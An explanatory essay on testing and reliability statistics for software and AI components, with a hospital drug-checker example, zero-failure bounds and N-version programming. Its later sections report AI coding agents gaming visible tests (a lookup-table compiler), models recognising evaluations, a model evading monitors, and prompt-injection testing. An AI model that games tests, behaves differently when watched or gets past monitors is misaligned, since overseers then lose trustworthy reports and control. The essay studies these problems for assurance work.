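When a learned component that checks a hospital's orders makes errors, a tester has to repeat tests to find out whether the errors are random or tied to particular orders. The hospital can remove most random errors by running each order three times and taking the majority verdict. Voting doesn't correct errors tied to particular orders, so the same few patients get a wrong verdict every day.

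Real models are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of runs. If each run had an independent 46% chance of success, the chance of a given task passing all 20 runs would be about one in five million, but 44 tasks passed every time and 77 failed every time. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, but its estimated rate for 20 successes in a row was only 18%. GPT-6 Astra's estimated rate for 20 in a row was 47%, not far below its 58% for a single run, so it was dependable on most of the tasks it could do.

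Failures can be just as consistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps, on multi-stage analysis. In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents got at least one of their three attempts wrong on every task.

A tester who runs 100 orders ten times each therefore doesn't have 1,000 independent tests from which to calculate a failure rate. Testing different orders gives more information about the average failure rate than repeating the same ones, but repeated runs show whether the errors are random.

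#### Errors within a long task

Whether errors are independent also matters within a single run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors at each step were independent, and concludes that errors are positively correlated. That explanation seems incomplete, because if the error rate per step stays the same and errors cluster, they should be concentrated in fewer runs, leaving more runs free of errors. An error rate that rises during the task would fit the finding better.

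*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models a run as a chain of states that ends in success or failure. In the simplest version, an agent at each step finishes correctly with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues. It succeeds within three steps with probability 0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36), or about 59%, and eventually with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The owner can use such a model to estimate how often the agent would succeed with a longer time limit, without rerunning every test. The method includes a check of whether the recorded runs fit the model, which it passed in seven controlled simulations. Nobody has yet validated it on raw records from the main agent benchmarks.

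Two runs can also reach the same verdict in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends measuring whether an agent takes similar actions each time, as well as whether it succeeds, because an agent whose actions vary is harder to audit. In the illustration, a model might block an order on one run because of the patient's kidneys and on the next because of a drug interaction that doesn't exist. It would pass both tests, but a pharmacist would want to know about the second reason.

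### Reworded tests

For a learned component, testers replace the single input of a unit test with a small set of inputs that require the same skill. They set a required pass rate in advance and run each input several times. This combines a unit test with a metamorphic relation, since rewording an input without changing its meaning must not change the verdict. Some variants should have a different correct verdict, so that a model can't pass by always giving the same answer.

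Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test of this kind at Google from questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The team proceeded in four steps:

1. Write a question that tests a single skill, and keep it only if at least one of five existing models gets it wrong at least once in four tries.
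2. Write variants that change names, the order of clauses or details of the picture. Each variant also has to defeat at least one existing model.
3. Give the original question to four people, who may not use a calculator or search the web, and keep it if at least three answer correctly.
4. Remove families with ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers, and cut the rest to four questions each.

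This left 136 families with 544 questions. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Six correct answers score 1, five score 1/3, four score 1/15, and fewer score 0. Multiplying the scores of the four questions gives the score of the family, which estimates how often a model would get 16 answers out of 16 right.

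Here is how a family for the invented drug-order model might look:

| Order | Correct verdict | Correct runs out of six | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40 mg daily, kidney value 52" | Block | 6 | 1 |
| "Kidney value 52. Start on 40 mg a day." | Block | 6 | 1 |
| "20 mg twice a day, kidney value 52" | Block | 5 | 1/3 |
| "15 mg daily, kidney value 52" | Approve | 6 | 1 |

The model is right on 23 of 24 runs (96%), but the family scores only 1/3. The low score also points to a possible weakness in adding up doses over a day.

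#### What the exam found

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. The last column below shows the result expected if each answer were independently correct at the single-try rate.

| Model | One try | Four tries at the same question | All 16 answers in a family | All 16, if independent |
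|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did much better than the independent calculation because many of their errors fell on the same questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer would therefore help with only some of the errors.

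Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three together accounted for 11. A hospital that uses one company's model to check another's can't assume that the two models' errors are independent.

Test results also depend on how much the model reasons before answering. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for complete families in mathematics and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on pictures fell by only three points. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. A test result therefore applies only to the model and setting tested, and the hospital would have to repeat the tests if it chose a cheaper setting.

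The researchers selected questions that had defeated earlier models, so error rates should be lower in ordinary use. People were also inconsistent. The four people tested were all correct on only 86 of the 136 original questions. The researchers didn't ask them to answer whole families repeatedly, so the exam can't show whether a person would beat 86%.

The oracle was another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared each answer with a reference. A second model reviewed the answers graded as wrong and judged that about 3% of them might be acceptable. The review didn't cover answers graded as correct, so it couldn't detect wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

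Testers can sometimes evaluate agents that act on a computer without grading text. *ReliabilityBench* defines success by comparing the state of the system before and after the run. For example, if an agent was supposed to cancel an order, a short program can check whether the order is gone from the database.

### Searching for the worst input

Families of questions test what somebody thought of asking. In 2019, Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind set out a way to look for failures that nobody had thought of. The tester takes a specification and measures how badly each input violates it. In symbols, let X be the set of permitted inputs, f(x) the component's output on input x, and V(x, f(x)) a number that is positive when the property fails and grows with the size of the violation. The search looks for

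x* = argmax V(x, f(x)) over all x in X,

which is the input that violates the property most.

The drug-order model might produce a probability of approval for each order. For an order it should block, V could be that probability minus 0.5. A search might start from an overdose order with an approval probability of 0.1, try many small wording changes that don't alter the medical facts, and keep the one that raises the probability most. If repeating this raises the probability to 0.3 and then to 0.6, the search has found an overdose that the model approves.

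The search can be far quicker than random testing because near misses guide it. If one order in a million triggers a failure, random testing needs about a million orders to find one. The search needs far fewer if orders close to the failure also have unusually high approval probabilities. If nearby orders give no sign of the failure, the search has no advantage.

Kohli and colleagues used two methods to search for failures in agents that learn by trial and error. The first adjusted the situation directly to make the agent's expected reward as low as possible. The second trained another model on past runs to predict which situations would cause failure, and concentrated the tests on those situations. They report finding failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone undetected. For image classifiers, the search can change individual pixels. In one of their examples,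 changing each pixel by less than 1% made a network more than 99% confident that an image of a sloth showed a race car.

#### A pass depends on the attacker

A search rarely tries every input, so the worst violation it finds may be smaller than the worst one that exists. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that finding n inputs that cause failure shows only that at least n exist, while security requires an upper bound on their number. They add that a model which resists one quick method of altering images may still fail against a slower one.

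That happened repeatedly in the field's early years. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers looked robust against weak attacks, but the same classifiers had an accuracy of essentially 0% against stronger ones. Goodfellow and Papernot released a library of standard attacks so that researchers could no longer make a defence look good by programming the attack badly. They wrote that resisting these attacks would conclusively show that a defence was strong. By their own argument, that claim goes too far, because somebody may invent a better attack later.

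OpenAI had a similar experience with language models. It retired two of its tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions in material that a model reads) because recent models had learned to pass almost everything in them. It now tests models against an automated attacker that it trains. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of this attacker's indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on the older tests and still fail to resist nearly 4% of a better attacker's attacks.

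Even 99.79% can be a weak result. If attempts were independent, a model that resists each one with that probability would withstand 100 attempts about 81% of the time and 1,000 about 12% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. OpenAI therefore reports some results by attacker budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

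Comparisons between models need similar care. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI's attackers wrote prompts to defeat its earlier models, so those models scored worse than Astra. The company acknowledges that their scores don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in training, to check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attackers. This is a good precaution, but the comparison would be fairer if an attacker searched for new prompts against each model. OpenAI's multi-turn tests come closer to this because the attackers adjust to the model's answers.

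When a vendor tells a hospital that its model "passed adversarial testing", the hospital should ask who attacked the model, with what access, and how many times they tried.

### Why neuron coverage fell short

Neuron coverage applies the idea of statement coverage to neural networks. An artificial neuron is a small calculation that produces a number, and a test covers the neuron if that number exceeds a chosen threshold. Later versions compare a neuron's output with those of its neighbours. One version is modelled on MC/DC and requires tests to show that simple features affect the complex features built from them.

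The analogy between covering neurons and covering statements is weak. In the rule-based checker, a statement that no test has run corresponds to some part of the hospital's policy, so the tester knows what to try next. When a neuron has stayed silent, the tester can't tell from that which order to try, and the neuron may have nothing to do with any requirement. Individual neurons are also too easy to cover. A handful of inputs might activate every neuron in a network while producing only a handful of its possible patterns of activity. A network with 100 neurons, each either active or silent, could in principle have 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, such patterns.

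Wiesbrock accepts that such measures can point to systematic errors but denies that they show whether a network performs its intended task. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, still listed the lack of adequate coverage measures among the weaknesses of testing AI systems.

Many researchers now measure coverage of the inputs instead. For a system that detects obstacles on railway tracks, testers list the kinds of weather, track, signal and obstacle that it may meet, and check which combinations the tests include. Wiesbrock adds that each combination should appear as often in the tests as it does in reality. His example is a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs correctly measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs correctly measures 86%. In Germany,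 which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

Representative tests are the right basis for estimating average performance, but they contain few examples of rare dangers. If one order in 1,000 is for a high dose to a patient with weak kidneys, a representative sample of 1,000 orders will include about one such case. The hospital needs a second test set of deliberately chosen dangerous orders, and should report the results for the two sets separately.

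### Components built to pass their tests

All of these methods assume that the tests are a fair sample of the task. That assumption fails if the component or its builder can adapt to the tests. In the extreme case, a vendor who knows the hospital's 300 test orders could store the correct verdicts in a table. The checker would then score 100% but be useless on any other order.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and could revise its program until it passed them. The researchers then ran hidden tests that used the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test required all three in one query. The specification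 already called for such combinations, and the researchers had a reference program for every task that passed both sets of tests.

The gap was the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. Nearly all agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Claude Code's programs scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests under all three strategies the researchers used to guide its revisions. Gaps tended to be larger for bigger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

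One agent was supposed to write a compiler, but it produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test programs in a table and returned the stored results.

A large program can pass the separate tests and fail the combined ones because its programmer gamed the tests or because they made honest mistakes in connecting its parts. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far in attributing the whole gap to gaming. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as it fits gaming. The lookup table is a clear case of gaming, but most of the gap could have either cause. Either way, the owner saw a score that overstated what the program could do.

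*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that was repairing Carbon, a library for handling dates. The agent noticed that the tests used the default settings and expected a certain kind of calendar arithmetic, and it wrote a special branch to match. The code might be right, but the agent chose it to satisfy the tests, so passing them gives little reason to expect correct results with other settings.

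#### Keeping some tests hidden

The usual remedy is to keep some tests from everyone who develops the component. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. Hidden tests have to differ in kind from the visible ones, as they did in *SpecBench*. If the hospital held back 100 orders written by the same pharmacist in the same style, a model could do well on them and still fail on another doctor's notes.

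Hidden tests also become less reliable when they are reused. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of the drug-order model, each of which is right on 90% of orders overall, and the hospital scores them all on the same 100 hidden orders. Chance alone makes the scores vary by about three points in either direction. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will probably reach about 95%, and the vendor will offer that version. The hospital can avoid this by limiting the number of submissions and testing the final version on new orders.

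### Models that recognise a test

Hidden tests help only if the component behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. An ordinary program can behave differently in a test by accident, but a language model may also do so because it detects that its input looks like a test. In the illustration, a patient named "Test Patient 7" born on 1 January 1900 would be an obvious clue.

Anthropic reported this problem in its own model, Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It had tested how the model behaved in extreme situations, using many variants of three scenarios. The model often wrote that it was probably in a test, and Anthropic chose not to publish the full results because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. Adding more variants of the same three scenarios would not have solved the problem.

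OpenAI states on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. The system card for GPT-6 Astra lists this awareness as a limit on its findings, and a later clarification warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

It is hard to measure how often a model recognises a test. According to Forkast, a news site, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or just as many but mentioned it less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, so such remarks may become less reliable evidence of recognition. Recognition is harmless if the model behaves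 as it would have otherwise. A tester can investigate this by comparing its behaviour on obvious and realistic tests.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows mathematically that no finite assessment can bound a component's later, unwatched behaviour if that behaviour depends on whether an assessment is taking place. This holds however many tests are run and however good the statistics are.

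#### Making tests realistic

One response is to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model responds to real, anonymised conversations before its release. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* gives the company's figures for GPT-5.2. The model classified 99.72% of traditional tests, 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. It therefore classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as it misclassified real ones.

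The method also aims to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that it correctly predicted, in 92% of cases, whether errors would become more or less common. For the harder test of problems whose frequency changed by a factor of more than 1.5, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that simulation gave a better estimate than the previous model's record in 8 of 11 cases, and than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small number of cases.

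Outsiders can't see a developer's private conversations, but OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave useful predictions even though it was two to three years old. The predictions were worst for technical work and for agents, where use had changed most. Agents are also harder to simulate because the tester has to supply realistic responses from every tool the agent uses.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is better evidence about everyday programming than a set of invented dilemmas, but ordinary work includes few of the extreme situations that Anthropic's three scenarios were meant to test. The hospital could similarly run the drug-order model on last year's orders, with names changed, and compare its verdicts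 with the pharmacists' decisions.

#### Watching the component in use

The other response is to keep observing the component after release. Singh's result assumes that nobody watches the behaviour after certification, and continued observation changes that assumption. OpenAI now monitors for signs of misbehaviour in all outside use of Astra that involves tools. This isn't a complete answer, because in OpenAI's own tests Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to.

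In the illustration, pharmacists could check a random tenth of the model's verdicts every day, chosen only after the model has answered. With 1,000 orders a day and one wrong verdict in 1,000, they would find an error about once every ten days. By then, about nine other wrong verdicts would have gone through unchecked.

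## Turning test runs without failures into a failure-rate claim

Suppose pharmacists check 3,000 randomly chosen verdicts from the drug-order model and find no mistakes. The model may still make mistakes, but if it made them often, the pharmacists would probably have seen one. If several assumptions hold, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The zero-failure bound

If a component fails on each run with probability p and the runs are independent, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p = 0.001 and n = 2,995, that probability is just under 5%. In general, n passes without a failure support the claim "the failure probability is at most p" with confidence 1 − a when

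(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ a, which means n ≥ ln a / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence and for small p, n is about 3/p. If the tester wants to allow one failure, the condition becomes

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> + np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup> ≤ a.

| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed with no failure, 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failure, 99% confidence | Runs needed with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
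| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |

The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. If the tester plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742, a component that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it can pass at either point. The figures for one failure also apply only if nobody repairs the fault, because a repaired component is a different component, so its count of runs starts again from zero.

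Good components can fail such a test. A model with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 orders, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 orders.

A confidence of 95% also doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models fail on one order in 1,000, and the other 100 never fail. About 45 of the 900 would pass the test, along with the 100 that never fail. So 31% of the models that passed would have the failure rate the test was meant to rule out.

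### Failure rates too low to measure

For critical systems on commercial aircraft, engineers work with a limit of about 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour. Testers count hours instead of runs for software that runs continuously, so claiming with 95% confidence that it meets this limit requires about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours without a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once, this would take about 34 years.

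Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, at the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A large commercial fleet can cover that distance much faster, but this exposes the public to cars whose safety has not yet been shown.

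In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid this problem. They first considered direct testing. For a system allowed a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

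They then considered reliability-growth models. Developers normally repair faults as they find them, and these models predict the failure rate of the latest version from the improvement so far. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would reach the aviation target. But the last of those 23 bugs would cause a failure only once in about 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, and at ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Better programs take longer to improve because their remaining bugs cause failures less often. The calculation also assumes that the trend holds at failure rates nobody has observed.

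The last method was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same execution is about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. At one execution a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

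Testing can't settle whether the failures are independent either. In their example, each version fails with probability 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, so independent versions would almost never fail together. If the versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, a team that tested the system for 100 years would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. The team might then conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

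This argument soundly shows that nobody could tell from test runs alone whether software had reached a failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>, but it doesn't rule out software reaching that rate.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of a small program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all used the same specification, which the researchers had improved using lessons from an earlier experiment.

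Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on about 1%. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

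Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The specification caused neither mistake. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with other versions.

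Voting still helped. According to figures the researchers published later, a system of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, making it roughly 18 times as reliable as an average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold. A hospital that buys three drug-order checkers could therefore expect some benefit, but it couldn't calculate how much by multiplying their failure rates.

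#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment's programs were small, that students had written them as coursework with too little testing, and that UCLA's own, more disciplined experiments had produced different results.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that UCLA had never tested whether failures were statistically independent. It had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. They added that UCLA's latest specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the versions could hardly differ. They also cited a NASA project that had produced 20 versions of another program, using a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence. Knight and John Kelly, one of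 the critics, belonged to the team that later published the NASA project's results (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, 1991).

Knight and Leveson clearly had the better case on the statistical question. The criticism that the experiments used students is stronger, because none of them used professional programmers, although nobody has shown that professionals would share fewer mistakes.

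The critics also argued that if three versions give three different wrong answers, the voter detects the disagreement and the system does not act on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. Their reply is right for an aircraft that needs continuous control, but a hospital can send a disputed order to a pharmacist, so only a shared wrong answer would be dangerous there.

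The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in the method has returned because language models make extra versions easy to produce. Assuming that these versions fail independently looks no safer than it did for earlier ones, because models from different companies often fail the same test question and separately written proof checkers have accepted the same invalid proof.

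### Where the arithmetic works

Many components don't need a failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Handling 29,956 items without a failure could support a claim that a robot meets this target. If the robot handles them only in a simulator, the result may understate the risk because simulated objects and surroundings differ from real ones.

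Testers may be able to measure even very low failure rates if a system acts rarely in use and can be run quickly in tests. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month in use could meet their ten-hour target after 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. They set such cases aside because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second whenever it is in use.

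Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that even a rough reliability estimate helps engineers decide what to improve. In his example, a system fails if part C fails, or if the software and a mechanical backup both fail. C fails at a rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> and the backup at 10<sup>−2</sup>. Engineers who assume that the software practically never fails will spend their effort on C. But if they can justify a claim of only 10<sup>−2</sup> for the software, then the software and backup fail together at a rate of about 10<sup>−4</sup>, ten times that of C, and this joint failure deserves attention first. The calculation assumes that the software and the backup fail independently, which is more plausible for a program and a mechanical part than for two programs.

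Ashmore's team at a British defence laboratory tested a control algorithm at 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would take less than eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests needed to claim a failure rate of 1 in a million at 99% confidence. For a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values, the same machine could test every possible input in under four hours, which would make statistics unnecessary. Most of the computing time went on the oracle, a specification that the computer could run. If pharmacists have to judge each case in the illustration, 4.61 million tests are infeasible.

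### Starting from prior evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a component's likely reliability before testing begins, such as how the developers worked or how well their earlier products performed. With Bayesian methods, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how far testing without failures can support a claim of very high reliability. Suppose an assessor's prior on the software's failure rate is exponential and, before testing, gives the software a 50% chance of running for b hours without a failure. After t hours of testing without a failure, the assessor should give it a 50% chance of running for another b + t hours without one. To end a 10,000-hour test with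 a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the assessor must have started with a 50% chance of the software running for 999,990,000 hours, so the claim rests almost entirely on the prior.

#### The chance that there are no faults

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, describe another way to support claims about long periods. A program without faults never fails, however long it runs. If the program is faultless with probability F, and otherwise fails on each use with probability q, then

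P(no failure in T uses) = F + (1 − F)(1 − q)<sup>T</sup> ≥ F.

They compare three systems over their whole working lives.

| System | Uses | Chance of no failure if q = 10<sup>−7</sup> and F = 0 | Chance of no failure if F = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system in a nuclear plant | 60 | 99.9994% | At least 90% |
| Flight-critical system on all aircraft of one type | 3.6 million | 70% | At least 90% |
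| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | Almost 0 | At least 90% |

For the cars, a 90% chance of faultlessness is far more useful than a proven failure rate of one in ten million, but the 90% is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini consider such a figure plausible for a very simple program that developers have checked thoroughly, or for one kind of failure that a formal proof excludes. They suggest looking at how many similar programs from the same company were faultless, but found that hardly anyone collects these statistics.

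Under the zero-failure bound, an assessor would need 29 faultless programs in a row to claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of a company's programs are faultless. The assessor would also somehow have to know that none of the 29 had any faults.

A high probability that a program has no faults also doesn't limit the damage if it does have one. The guidance software of the first Ariane 5 rocket contained a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. One realistic test would have exposed it, so testing remains useful even when it can't support the final claim.

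#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can justify a complete prior. With conservative Bayesian inference, they need only a partial one, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". The method gives the lowest confidence that results from any prior that fits this statement (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022).

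Suppose a hospital wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior that fits the 80% statement puts 80% of the probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and the other 20% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but failures are hardest to catch. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the confidence is

(0.8 × 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>) / (0.8 × 0.9999<sup>1000</sup> + 0.2 × 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) = 0.724 / (0.724 + 0.074), or about 91%.

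| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 or better | Confidence in 1 in 1,000 or better after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 91% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 96% | 830 |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the failure rate is low needs more than the 2,995 tests of the zero-failure bound, because this method supports a stronger claim. It gives the probability that the failure rate is low, whereas the bound gives only the probability that a bad component would have passed. Without prior knowledge, the method never yields any confidence, because it has to allow for a prior under which the component is certainly bad.

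Running fewer tests is justified only if the evidence supports the assessor's starting confidence. If the hospital runs 1,731 tests because its assessor started at 80% confidence, but the evidence justified only 50%, the final confidence is 83% instead of 95%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to the probability that software will work without failure for a given number of future uses, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to tests whose results may be correlated.

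### What every bound assumes

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) warn that it usually doesn't work when companies add up the hours their software has run without a failure and put the total into a formula. In one hypothetical example, a client has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. But everything that enters the system between start-up and shutdown can affect what it does next, so each such period counts as one very long input, and hardly any of these inputs will occur again.

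The bound depends on at least four assumptions: the runs are independent, the operational profile is faithful, the oracle is reliable, and the component does not change. In the illustration, 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, but they support a much weaker claim if an assumption fails.

| Assumption | How it might fail | What 3,000 clean tests then support at 95% confidence |
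|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | The tests repeat 300 orders ten times each, and any errors are tied to particular orders | 1 in 100 |
| Faithful operational profile | One kind of order is 100 times as common on the ward as in the tests | 1 in 10 |
| Reliable oracle | The pharmacists notice only 80% of wrong verdicts | 1 in 800 |
| Unchanged component | The vendor updates the model after the tests | Nothing about the new model, without a further argument |

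The profile is often the hardest of these to get right. Suppose the model fails on 5% of high-dose orders for patients with weak kidneys and never on anything else. The hospital takes its tests from general wards, where 1 order in 500 is of this kind. The failure rate there is 0.002 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000, so the model has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The hospital then installs it on the kidney ward, where 1 order in 5 is of this kind. The failure rate there is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 100, ten times the limit the hospital believes it has established.

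A hospital that knows both profiles can correct for the difference. If w<sub>i</sub> is the share of order type i in the tests and v<sub>i</sub> its share on the ward, the failure rate on the ward is at most

max(v<sub>i</sub> / w<sub>i</sub>) × the failure rate in the tests.

Here the largest ratio is 100, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 10, which is nearly useless. If the tests include no orders of some type, the ratio is infinite and the tests give no bound. The same is true for situations never seen before.

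Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future inputs have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The combination never appears in the operating records, but if it occurs in the new application, the software stops doing its job.

Their requirement is stricter than is mathematically necessary. If the test and operational profiles differ only in a share s of the inputs, and a failure doesn't affect later runs, the failure rate in operation can exceed the rate in testing by at most s. But for a claim of 1 in 1,000, a change in even 1% of the inputs could make the true rate about ten times the claimed rate.

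Testers may also not know what the software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not use satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a device that jams the signals, the program soon stopped working properly.

### A certificate for neural networks

The EU's AI Act requires developers to show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, but sets no maximum failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes to fill this gap with a certificate based on statistical tests.

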